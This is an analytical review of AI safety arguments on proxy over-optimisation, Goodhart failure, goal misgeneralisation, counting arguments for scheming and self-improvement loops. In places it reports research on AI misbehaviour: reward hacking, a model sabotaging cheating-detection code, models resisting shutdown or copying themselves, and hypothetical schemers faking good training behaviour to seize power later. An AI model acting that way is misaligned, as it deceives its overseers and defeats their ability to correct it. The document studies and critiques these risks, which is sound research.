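In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to prove that optimising a fixed proxy competently enough normally leads to disaster. Their proxies are consequentialist, meaning they score outcomes, such as whole histories of observations, regardless of which actions produced them.

The argument starts from the difference between behaving randomly and competently pursuing a random goal. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world. Suppose that 990,000 of a million policies leave the world unchanged and the other 10,000 each lead to a different bad outcome. A random policy is harmless 99% of the time. If each of the 10,001 outcomes gets a random score, the highest-scoring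 policy is bad 99.99% of the time. The highest-scoring of ten randomly drawn policies is bad only about 5% of the time.

Marklund and colleagues then ask how many bits of information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe. Their theorem states that

bits ≥ (1/a) × KL(v‖w).

- The attainability a is the probability that an agent with full knowledge of the environment could bring about a given outcome, for whichever outcome makes this probability highest.
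- The safety threshold v is the average true reward that the agent must reach.
- The level w is the average true reward from maximising an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation.
- KL(v‖w) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and w.

The KL factor is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because that outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy must also identify alternatives.

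In a simplified case that illustrates the proof, each outcome is independently safe (true reward 1) with probability s and unsafe (true reward 0) otherwise.

1. Deal the outcomes at random into L = 1/a groups. The environment then makes one randomly chosen group attainable.
2. The designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows which group that will be. The proxy therefore determines what the agent would choose in every group.
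3. A choice made without information about the true reward is safe with probability s. To make the choice in group i safe with probability vᵢ, the proxy must contain at least KL(vᵢ‖s) bits about the rewards in that group.
4. The groups' rewards are independent, so the bits add up. By the convexity of KL divergence, the total is at least L × KL(v‖s), where v is the average of the vᵢ.

If one outcome in a million is safe, each has a one in a billion chance of being attainable, and the agent must be safe 90% of the time, the KL factor is about 17.5 bits. The proxy then needs about 17.5 billion bits, or 2.2 gigabytes.

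Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent, where specifying one outcome takes terabytes and this is multiplied by millions or billions of alternatives. But the length of an outcome's description is only an upper limit on the KL factor, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one history in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to identify a safe one, even if each history takes a terabyte to describe.

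They also prove that limited optimisation can help. The agent maximises λ times the proxy minus its KL divergence from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies. As λ rises from zero, the true reward initially changes at a rate equal to the average covariance between the policies' proxy and true rewards. If the proxy is k times the true reward plus independent noise, this covariance is k times the variance of the true reward among those policies. It is positive unless the policies are all equally good, even if k is so small that the proxy contains almost no information. Weakly optimising a very poor proxy can therefore beat every uninformed policy, although the theorem doesn't establish how large λ can safely be.

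### Does the bound cover current systems?

The premises of Marklund and colleagues' theorem are much narrower than their claim that the results apply to any objective modern industrial AI development produces.

Its true rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is good doesn't help predict whether any other is. If the true reward were a weighted sum of 1,000 known features, with 16 bits per weight, 16,000 bits would specify it exactly, regardless of which outcomes turned out to be attainable. Human preferences are surely more complicated, but reward models are useful only because judgements about some outputs help predict judgements about others.

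An extension of the theorem allows groups of similar outcomes with identical rewards, as long as rewards are independent between groups. The attainability a is then the probability of reaching some outcome in the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping barely helps, because a doesn't change if all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same environments. But an agent may be able to reach some member of a broad group in almost any environment. If "the world stays much as it is" were such a group, a would be close to 1, and the bound in the example would fall from 17.5 billion bits to about 17.5.

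The true reward must also be independent of which outcome distributions are attainable. This premise is hard to defend because people have shaped the world to suit themselves, which makes easily reached outcomes better than random ones. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses a grid example in which the agent starts near the human's favourite state. The agent's attainable trajectories therefore give some information about the true reward, and the premise fails. The premise is more plausible for an agent so powerful that its starting point hardly limits it, but such an agent can attain almost anything, which raises *a* and weakens the bound.

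Finally, the designer must choose the proxy without using any information about the environment beyond what the true reward provides. RLHF developers, by contrast, collect comparisons of outputs that a policy produced, and they can collect more as the policy changes. In the simplified case, a designer who knew which group was attainable would need to identify only one safe outcome. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limit and propose continually updating the proxy as a possible remedy, but they leave the analysis to future work.

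The researchers have since revised their definition of catastrophe as well. The earlier definition depended on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, and they now consider this problematic because it relies on facts about the environment that are not obvious. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses two other reference points. Baseline value is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the expected true reward of a very simple trajectory that is unrelated to human preferences, such as a Minecraft world with random blocks where a city used to be. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

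V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

In the grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance is 0.5-catastrophic at 3.9 or below. This scale distinguishes a broken vase from a ruined city, but it doesn't predict which an agent will cause.

### Does the optimiser have to be exact?

The definition in *Correlated Proxies* and the theorem of Marklund and colleagues both refer to a policy that maximises the proxy exactly. Approximate versions of both are possible, though under different conditions.

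If one corner of a finite MDP's polytope is the unique maximum of the proxy, the proxy falls by at least some κ > 0 per unit of distance from that corner. A policy whose proxy reward is within ε of the maximum must therefore lie within ε/κ of the corner, so its true reward is close to the corner's. For the robot with true reward p − 1.5q, every policy that achieves more than 89% of the possible gain in proxy reward has lower true reward than the starting policy. In a large MDP, κ can be tiny because a very different policy may have almost the same proxy reward, and the bound is then too loose to tell us much about approximate optimisers.

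Marklund and colleagues state no approximate version of their bound, but their proof doesn't require exact maximisation. The simplified proof works for any rule that chooses an outcome using only the proxy, the list of attainable outcomes and independent randomness. The general proof extends in the same way, so it also covers an agent that picks at random from the attainable outcomes in the top 1% by proxy reward. Both proofs depend on the agent ignoring which policies lead to which outcomes.

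Ordinary training doesn't meet this condition. It starts from a particular policy and changes it gradually, so the result depends on what that policy already does and which behaviours are close to it. The same is true of best-of-n and training with a KL penalty. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained with early stopping and deployed with frozen weights does not explicitly optimise an objective. They leave the question of whether it might behave as if it did to future research.

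## Does imperfect training by itself imply harmful over-optimisation?

No training run matches its objective perfectly, and no objective captures everything the developers want. Maier and colleagues start from these two facts and argue in five steps that developers must limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems.

1. Training never produces a model that exactly satisfies its objective.
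2. The objective is itself only a proxy for what the developers intend.
3. Nobody can tell in advance whether the resulting gap will make the true reward fall under strong optimisation. For general-purpose systems, such a fall is "a plausible default".
4. Since nobody can locate the turning point in advance, developers need a principled limit on optimisation.
5. Without a limit, capable agents will come to resist correction, and people will lose control of them.

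### Imperfect fits and imperfect objectives

Step 1 contradicts what Maier and colleagues call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption (OSA). The OSA holds if no function, including those the network can't compute, has a lower true error than the trained model.

Training can be perfect on some simple tasks. If every ripe melon weighs over 2 kg and every unripe one under 1 kg, any cutoff between 1 and 2 kg classifies every melon correctly. But a language model would need to assign exactly the right probability to every next token in every context, and no finite training run achieves that. Step 1 still holds despite Maier and colleagues' mistake about the sign of the optimisation error, because the total shortfall can't be negative.

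Step 2 is also hard to deny. People's preferences are vague and depend on context, and a reward model learns them from a finite number of judgements.

Neither step depends on a small model class, exact optimisation, independent data or realisability. When one of those premises fails, step 1 becomes easier to defend, because the model has another way to miss its objective.

### A gap has no direction

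Step 3 is harder to establish, because a gap between proxy and true reward doesn't determine what optimisation will do. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which the world has two valuable features, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. Limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can be negative. The true reward is x + y, but the proxy measures only x. The proxy is highest at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0.

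Suppose an optimiser increases x first and cuts y only when it has to.

| Starting point (x, y) | True reward at the start | Highest true reward on the way | True reward at the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |

The true reward declines in both cases, but it ends below its starting value only in the second. As in the hospital example, it wouldn't decline at all if the omitted feature mattered little enough.

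Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, that does imply harm. Some omitted feature must start above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum must be worse than the starting state. If optimisation converges to the proxy's maximum, the true reward eventually falls below its starting value. The condition holds when the starting state is (3, 3) but not when it is (2, 2). It improves on the condition used in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which excludes any true reward with a lower limit and guarantees harm only if omitted features can fall far enough.

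Actual Balance also avoids a difficulty in Maier and colleagues' argument. They argue that even one person rarely has a coherent utility function, yet step 3 assigns every model a true reward. Neth's condition requires only an ordering of states from better to worse, which need not rank every pair of states.

This argument does derive harm, but its premises don't follow from steps 1 and 2. Actual Balance is a claim about what people value and how good things already are. Convergence to the proxy's maximum is a strong assumption about training, and step 1 gives reason to doubt it. Neth also notes that the result concerns only the long run and doesn't establish how quickly harm arrives.

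### What the tail theorems support

Maier and colleagues rely mainly on theorems about the discrepancy, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward. They claim that a decline can be avoided only if the discrepancy has a thinner tail than the true reward, and that this is unlikely when a proxy leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained.

The requirement is too strong, because in the exponential case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed, the true reward only levels off even though the discrepancy has the thicker tail.

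A proxy can rank models perfectly even if the discrepancy between it and the true reward has a thick tail. Suppose the true reward G is standard normal and the proxy is G³. The discrepancy, G³ − G, has a much thicker tail than G, but the proxy ranks every model correctly, so selecting on it is as good as selecting on G. Stretching or compressing a proxy's scale changes the discrepancy without changing which models score highest. Wahi likewise warns that the gap between proxy and true reward depends on the proxy's units and offset. Tail thickness therefore can't determine the outcome without a further assumption about how the discrepancy relates to the true reward.

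The usual assumption is that a model's discrepancy, its proxy reward minus its true reward, is independent of its true reward. A model with true reward g passes a proxy threshold m if its discrepancy is at least m − g, so under this assumption models with a higher g are at least as likely to pass. The average true reward of the models that pass therefore can't be lower than the average of all the models, however thick the discrepancy's tails are. Strict selection can still lose gains that milder selection would have achieved.

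Maier and colleagues count any such loss as "strong" Goodhart failure. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve that term for cases where the true reward falls to its minimum, which cannot happen if the discrepancy is independent of the true reward, unless all models are equally good. Maier and colleagues fear that systems' behaviour may become "progressively opposed" to what developers intended, but this would require the discrepancy to depend on the true reward in a harmful way.

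Such dependence is plausible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender system whose users develop a taste for whatever they have already seen. The test used to choose a recommender underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 candidates, test scores and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8, but the candidate with the best test score has a true satisfaction score of 986, while the highest true score is 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems. They say their theorems "do not apply" to deployed algorithms, where independence probably fails, and conclude only that the risk "cannot be excluded".

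Majka and El-Mhamdi's results on dependence cover only light-tailed true rewards. They don't cover the case where the true reward is heavy-tailed and the discrepancy depends on it, which may be the relevant case for systems that can do enormous good or harm.

Moving from "cannot be excluded" to "a plausible default" therefore requires a judgement about what real discrepancies are like. In an online summary, Maier and colleagues go further, saying that pushing optimisation too far "likely leads to catastrophic Goodhart failures", but none of the theorems gives a probability for this.

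### Fitting errors and wrong objectives

Maier and colleagues also treat estimation error as a second kind of misspecification, to which the same reasoning applies. We can write the total discrepancy as

training score − true reward = (training score − score on new data) + (score on new data − true reward).

Here both scores use the proxy. The first bracket is an error in fitting the objective, and the second is an error in the objective itself.

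Fitting error can do only limited damage if it is small. Suppose the training score is within ε of the score on new data for both an earlier and a later model, and the later model has the higher training score. Then

new-data score of the later model ≥ its training score − ε
≥ training score of the earlier model − ε
≥ new-data score of the earlier model − 2ε.

If ε is 3 percentage points, the score on new data can fall by at most 6 points. Developers can measure ε with held-out data and usually reduce it by collecting more data, but adding labels with the same flaws doesn't shrink the second bracket. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) accordingly treats over-optimisation as several distinct failures, and its definition also includes optimisation that has merely stopped helping.

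Maier and colleagues propose stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity. Stopping early leaves more optimisation error, and a smaller model class generally has more approximation error, so both remedies can move the model further from satisfying its objective. These remedies make sense only if the danger comes from satisfying a flawed objective too well, so their conclusion depends more on the flaw in the objective than on imperfect training. Maier and colleagues partly recognise this, since they say that approximation and optimisation errors don't change the objective.

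Marklund and colleagues likewise attribute catastrophe to an agent's competence at pursuing a flawed proxy, not to imperfect training.

### The precautionary argument

Maier and colleagues have a good reply to these objections. If passing the turning point causes irreversible harm, we don't need to prove that a decline is the default. Suppose one more stage of optimisation is worth 1 if it is safe and −1,000 if it isn't, and let p be the probability that it is unsafe. The expected value is (1 − p) − 1,000p, which is positive only if p is below about 0.1%, so a developer who thinks the stage is 99% likely to be safe should still stop.

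If the harm were reversible and meant a loss of only 2, continuing would be worthwhile whenever p was below one third. The developer could also learn from the mistake and go back to an earlier model. Not knowing the turning point therefore matters much more when the harm is irreversible.

This precautionary argument recommends an action, whereas a derivation would show that the true reward falls under stated conditions. The recommendation depends on estimates of the probability of harm, the size of the harm and the benefits lost by stopping, and the theorems about proxies provide none of these. Someone could therefore reject the claim that decline is the default and still accept the recommendation, or accept the theorems and reject the recommendation because they think harm is very unlikely.

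Developers also can't work out where to put the limit from ignorance alone. If they know nothing about the turning point, they may have already passed it, and they have no point from which to measure a "safety margin". By the same calculation, they should have stopped at the first stage if p had been 1% then too. To set a useful limit, they need some reason to think that p rises with further optimisation, for example because the policy is moving away from the outputs that its reward model learned from. Stopping too soon also has a downside, because limited optimisation of even a poor proxy can be valuable.

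Limiting optimisation isn't always the right remedy, either. If the true reward falls from the start, any amount of optimisation is too much. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that reducing optimisation pressure doesn't repair an unreliable reward signal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) avoids having to find a turning point by training a policy against a set of proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward. Developers then need good reason to believe the proxies are that closely correlated with the true reward. Neth objects more generally to relying on sets of proxies, because every proxy in a set may omit a feature that nobody can measure.

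### Can developers find the turning point?

Maier and colleagues argue that the tail of the discrepancy is inaccessible because nobody can express the true reward mathematically. But developers can sample the true reward without a formula by collecting many human judgements, since a person can judge whether an answer is helpful without being able to define helpfulness.

HedgeTune, the algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues, uses samples like these to estimate the best number of candidates for best-of-n. In their more realistic test, they used small proxy reward models to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The estimate uses outputs from the reference policy, so a developer can make it before selecting anything. When people can judge the answers, a developer can therefore sometimes locate the turning point in advance.

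The method still needs true-reward labels, which Khalaf and colleagues took from another reward model, AlpacaRM. As a practical substitute, they suggest a language-model judge or a more expensive reward model, but either may make some of the same errors as the proxy. The labels must also cover the outputs that strong optimisation would select, and a small sample may not contain those outputs.

Suitable labels probably don't exist for the cases that Maier and colleagues fear most. Developers can't let thousands of agents take control of an energy grid in order to grade the results. The harm might appear only after deployment, so the first reliable label could come too late. Developers can test for warning signs in controlled experiments, but they need a reason to think those signs appear before the turning point. Kovarik (2024) takes no position on whether AI will cause human extinction, but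 argues that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the underlying dynamics either way.

Neth suggests a less demanding approach, "chill optimization". Developers stop optimising a proxy when results start getting worse, build a better proxy if they can, and try again. They only need to know whether the true reward is rising or falling. This could work for a university that rewards publication counts and notices that the quality of its research is dropping. With a capable AI system, it also requires that the system let people switch it off, which step 5 puts in doubt.

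### From proxy failure to loss of control

People can still control an agent when its true reward declines. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. The proxy failed badly, but the agent had no way to stop anyone from changing its reward. Marklund and colleagues note that most published examples of reward hacking are benign.

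Maier and colleagues link imperfect training to harmful over-optimisation through instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. An agent can usually achieve its goal better if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and gains resources. They infer that training for high performance will favour agents that resist control. They acknowledge that this step is a separate assumption and that some philosophers dispute it.

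The tail theorems don't support this step, because they describe which models have high proxy scores and how good those models are, but not whether a model has goals or plans ahead. In addition, resisting shutdown raises a training score only if training includes situations where shutdown would lower the score and the model can resist it. A chatbot rewarded for a single reply may never face such a situation, while an agent that works on a task for days might.

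Step 1 also weakens step 5. One of the formal results that Maier and colleagues cite for instrumental convergence concerns optimal policies, which training doesn't produce according to step 1. In effect, they respond with the weaker claim that self-preserving models tend to score higher, so training favours them. This doesn't require an exact optimum, but it does require evidence about what real training rewards. They cite experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or avoid shutdown. These experiments show that current methods can produce such behaviour, but not that more optimisation against a flawed proxy makes it more common.

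Finally, Maier and colleagues use the OSA's failure to argue that developers can't reliably train instrumental goals out of a system, because even a correct specification doesn't guarantee that the trained model will satisfy it. But by the same reasoning, an objective that rewards power-seeking doesn't guarantee a power-seeking model.

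## Can goal drift be derived, or only compared to overfitting?

A training objective doesn't determine what a trained model will pursue, so a model can end up with the wrong goal even when the proxy reward equals the true reward. People use "goal drift" for at least three different changes, and an argument for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it on new inputs. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right end. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels largely fixed the problem.

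A model's goals can also change as training continues. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly did not develop the other misbehaviour.

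Finally, an agent can drift during one long deployment, with its weights fixed. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested agents by giving them a goal in their instructions and then exposing them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text. Theories about which goals training selects can't explain this drift by themselves, because no training occurs during it.

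### What equal loss proves

One result about learned goals needs none of the premises that fail for deep networks.

1. The training loss depends on a policy only through what the policy does on the training inputs.
2. Suppose that a policy pursuing goal A and a policy pursuing goal B do the same thing on all of those inputs.
3. Then both have the same loss, and the loss can't favour either.

The proof still works in reinforcement learning, where the policy affects its own inputs. Two policies that act identically in every state they reach start in the same states, take the same actions, and so move to the same next states with the same probabilities. By induction, this holds for the whole run, so they collect the same reward. If they agree on every state the training environment can produce, more training data of the same kind won't distinguish them either.

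The proof shows that the goal is underdetermined, but not which goal training will produce. Suppose one designer wants the agent to collect a coin and another wants it to reach the end of the level. If the coin is always at the end during training, both could use the same training run and get the same agent. If that agent still runs to the end when the coin is elsewhere, it has misgeneralised for the first designer but done what the second wanted. To derive an error, we need to know which goals training favours and how they relate to the intended one.

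Training's implicit bias can favour one solution over others with equal loss. Underdetermination doesn't by itself mean that the intended goal is unlikely. Even after Langosco and colleagues moved some of the coins, countless policies still fitted the training levels, but training didn't produce the ones that collect the coin in those levels and do something absurd everywhere else.

### Counting schemers

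The counting argument is meant to supply a direction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets it out in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), which considers "schemers", models that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later.

1. A model that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model must want gold coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
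2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because performing well in training would help it pursue that goal later.
3. There are therefore more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other kinds.
4. Other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

To see what step 4 assumes, let N be the number of high-scoring models of each kind, and w the average probability that training produces any particular one of them. Then

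odds of a schemer = (N_schemer/N_other) × (w_schemer/w_other).

Counting estimates the first factor. Step 4 follows only if the second is not too small.

Carlsmith has doubts about this step himself. He says that if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we still can't conclude that Bob ate Chinese food, because Bob may prefer Mexican. He also imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and large training runs have far more steps.

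This reply works only if something in training favors the non-schemer. The loss doesn't when both models behave identically. Training might still favor the non-schemer because schemers need to do extra reasoning, as Carlsmith notes, and a model could use that computation to score higher instead.

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the "hazy" counting argument. According to this argument, a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good reason to dismiss it. He describes the argument as unprincipled and informal. It also depends on the assumptions that advanced models will have goals, understand their situation and be able to scheme with almost no loss of performance.

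### The same count predicts overfitting

In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always overfit. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. More functions overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning training should find one that overfits.

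A network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples illustrates this. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers. Networks trained on the task generalised, even though only roughly one in 10 to the power of 185 million of the functions that fit the 992 examples gets more than half of the other pairs right.

Networks can learn such bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on other data. These networks had test accuracies below 53%, where guessing gives 50%, but their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network with 98.5% test accuracy.

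Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give all possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we describe the possibilities, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. If we draw a random chord across a circle, the probability that it is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, we could count goals by their descriptions in English, by the weight settings that produce them or by the behaviour they lead to.

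A commenter on that post replied that goals friendly to humans are rare under almost any description. The post's author answered with an analogy to evolution, which readily produces legs even though most of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it none. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how training works.

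### Counting programs instead of functions

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger and other defenders of the counting argument replied that we should count programs or weight settings instead of functions. Simple functions have many more implementations than complex ones, so this count need not predict overfitting.

The addition example shows why. Suppose a program that adds takes 1,000 bits. A program that fits the 992 examples without finding the pattern has to store the answers, which takes about 14.3 bits each, or about 14,200 in total. If we write programs by flipping coins, we get the adder with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and a memorising program with probability about 2⁻¹⁴²⁰⁰.

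We can apply the same method to goals. Suppose it takes g bits to specify the intended goal, and s extra bits to make a capable model scheme. The probability that coin flips produce a model with the intended goal is then proportional to 2⁻ᵍ. A schemer needs the s bits, but its goal can be almost anything, so its probability is roughly proportional to 2⁻ˢ. Schemers are more likely if s is smaller than g.

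One defender argued that s should be small, since a very capable system can already plan and deceive. He agreed that the argument is weak for systems that can't scheme, such as the coin-collecting agent. The corrected argument avoids the absurd prediction about overfitting, but its conclusion depends on s and g, which nobody has measured in a real network. Gradient descent also doesn't choose weights at random.

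### Why good generalisation doesn't settle the goal

Belrose and Pope's comparison shows that we can't infer a probability directly from a count. It doesn't show that training favours the intended goal, because overfitting and misgeneralised goals fail different tests.

A held-out test set reveals overfitting, but an agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin still does well on new levels if the coin is at the right-hand end. A schemer also does well on new inputs as long as it has reason to behave. Networks usually pass held-out tests, which is evidence that training avoids functions that fail them, but this doesn't show which goal a network learned, because all the goals in dispute pass.

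Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting an argument for scheming doesn't by itself justify such a low figure. They also briefly mention some evidence that scheming is unlikely, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could misbehave without being caught. This is a reason to think w_schemer is small, but it comes from research on functions in general, not from experiments on goals.

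They also question whether networks have a separate "goal slot" that training could fill with one goal or another. On their view, a goal is only a way of summarising behaviour. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes N surgical plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to cause a lawsuit. If N is very large, they expect the system to choose plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever without performing surgery. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling operations.

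The example is a good objection to assuming that a system will pursue any score it computes internally, but the hospital's patients would still go untreated. Goal misgeneralisation doesn't depend on a goal slot either, since we can describe the coin agent's failure entirely by where it runs.

### Which goal is simpler?

If training favours simple solutions, we might be able to predict a model's goal by asking which candidate is simplest. Carlsmith finds such arguments often "problematically vague" about what simplicity means and how training selects for it. Under one definition, an algorithm is simpler if it can be written in shorter code. Belrose and Pope point out that if the coding language gives short codes to likely hypotheses, then "simpler" just means "more likely", and we can't use our intuitions about simplicity to identify the likely hypothesis.

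Simplicity arguments can also point towards safety. Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* discusses the worry that a model trained to imitate humans might contain a goal-directed part that decides what to pay attention to, and that this part might try to take over the world's resources to predict more accurately. The paper compares two hypotheses the part could hold about its own actions. In one, its actions affect only the computation that produces the next prediction. In the other, they also affect the outside world through the computer's hardware. Both fit all its past experience, because its choices have never visibly affected the world before a prediction was finished. The first hypothesis is simpler, so the part should conclude that it can't affect the outside world, and should never try to.

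This argument has the same structure as the argument for misalignment. In both, two hypotheses fit the past and the simpler one is selected, but here the conclusion differs because the simpler one is harmless. The argument doesn't extend to an agent trained by acting in the outside world, because the agent's experience would contradict the simpler hypothesis.

### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, where different weight settings can compute the same function. The theory gives a precise definition of one kind of simplicity. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) uses it to argue that training might produce a simple, misaligned solution rather than an accurate, aligned one.

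Suppose region U of the possible weights contains a simple solution and region V a more complex one that fits better. After n examples, and leaving out smaller terms,

log odds of U over V ≈ (λ_V − λ_U) ln n − n(ℓ_U − ℓ_V).

Here ℓ is the average loss and λ is the local learning coefficient, which is lower when a wider range of nearby weights fits almost as well. The simplicity term grows with ln n and the loss term with n, the number of examples, so the better-fitting solution is eventually favored. If the two solutions differ by 10 in λ and by 0.001 in ℓ, the simpler one is favored until n reaches about 117,000.

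Suppose the two solutions behave identically on everything in the training distribution. The loss term is then zero, and the odds in favour of the simpler solution grow as n to the power λ_V − λ_U. If λ_V − λ_U is 10, the odds are 10³⁰ to 1 after 1,000 examples, and more data of the same kind increases them further. According to the theory, a Bayesian learner therefore favours the simpler solution even though both have the same loss.

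The formula doesn't determine whether the intended goal is U or V. If the intended goal had the lower λ, the formula would favour it. As an illustration, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call the simple solution misaligned. They argue that human values contain many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that ignores some of them may be simpler. This claim about human values and network weights is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

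The coin experiment fits this picture loosely. "Run right" may well be simpler than "find the coin", and the agent learned it when both fitted equally well. Moving a few coins raised the loss of "run right", and the agent then learned to find the coin. But we can predict without singular learning theory that changing the reward for running right can change what the agent learns.

The theory's direct support comes from a study, cited by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, of transformers trained on linear regression problems. The transformers first approached a general solution with a low λ and later settled on a memorised one with a higher λ. The formula predicts this order if more training acts like more data. The study looked at which functions the transformers learned and didn't involve competing goals. Gradient descent also need not find the weights a Bayesian learner would favour, and Pepin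 Lehalleur and colleagues leave reinforcement learning as a further challenge.

### Selection over repeated rounds

Some systems improve themselves by proposing changes to their own instructions or code and keeping the changes that score better on a test. This repeats the selection that causes the optimizer's curse over many rounds. Hu and Tang (2026) analyze one round of this selection in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

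Each round starts from the current version and produces K candidates. Candidate k's true effect on accuracy, Δₖ, is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s. Its measured effect is Δₖ + c + ηₖ, where c is an error that all the candidates share and ηₖ is the candidate's own error, with standard deviation e. All these quantities are independent, and each round uses fresh test items.

Comparing candidates with the round's average cancels the shared error c, so the normal regression formula applies as it does to best-of-n, now with slope h² = s²/(s² + e²). The winner's expected measured advantage over that average is S = κ√(s² + e²), where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for K = 4. Its expected true advantage is R = h²S, so the measurement overstates the advantage by S − R on average.

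R = h²S is the breeder's equation from genetics. A farmer who breeds from the heaviest animals gets heavier offspring only to the extent that the differences in weight are heritable. In the loop, real differences between candidates correspond to heritable differences in weight.

Suppose s is 3 percentage points, e is 4, K is 4 and there is no shared error. Then h² = 0.36, and the winner appears 5.2 points better than the round's average but is only 1.9 points better. If the average proposal has no effect on accuracy (μ = 0), adopting the winner improves the system by about 1.9 points. If the average proposal lowers accuracy by 4 points (μ = −4), the winner has an average measured gain of 1.2 points but an average true loss of 2.1.

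A greedy loop accepts the winner whenever its measured gain is positive. With μ = −4, the changes it accepts have an average measured gain of 3.3 points and an average true loss of 1.4. The system's accuracy would then decline while its log showed only improvements. With no shared error, the best rule for a single round is to accept only measured gains above −μe²/s², which here is 7.1 points. Selection on a noisy score therefore leads to decline only when the proposals are harmful enough, and μ is an input to the theory.

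### Reused tests and lock-in

Most real loops reuse the same test items, which breaks the assumption that the items are fresh. The current version won earlier rounds partly by luck on those items, so new candidates have to beat an inflated score. If that score is 10 points too high, a candidate that is truly 5 points better, but was not lucky on these items, appears 5 points worse and is rejected. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It can block harmful changes as well as useful ones, so it could slow drift but also preserve an early mistake.

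Hu and Tang tested such loops with Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions (TREC), sorting banking queries (Banking77) and solving mathematics problems, and measured accuracy on 600 separate items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did. The average effect of these later rewrites ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points, so μ was negative, which is necessary for decline.

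In the preregistered runs, the final score on a reused set of 16 items was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on the separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Accuracy on the separate items didn't generally fall, and on TREC the smaller model's rose by 13.7 points even with 16 reused items. Earlier exploratory runs showed a decline on Banking77, but it did not replicate. The new runs ended 0.6 points below the start, with a standard error of 0.7. For accepted changes after the first, the measured gains were inflated by less than the fresh-item theory implied, which is consistent with lock-in but doesn't establish that lock-in was the cause.

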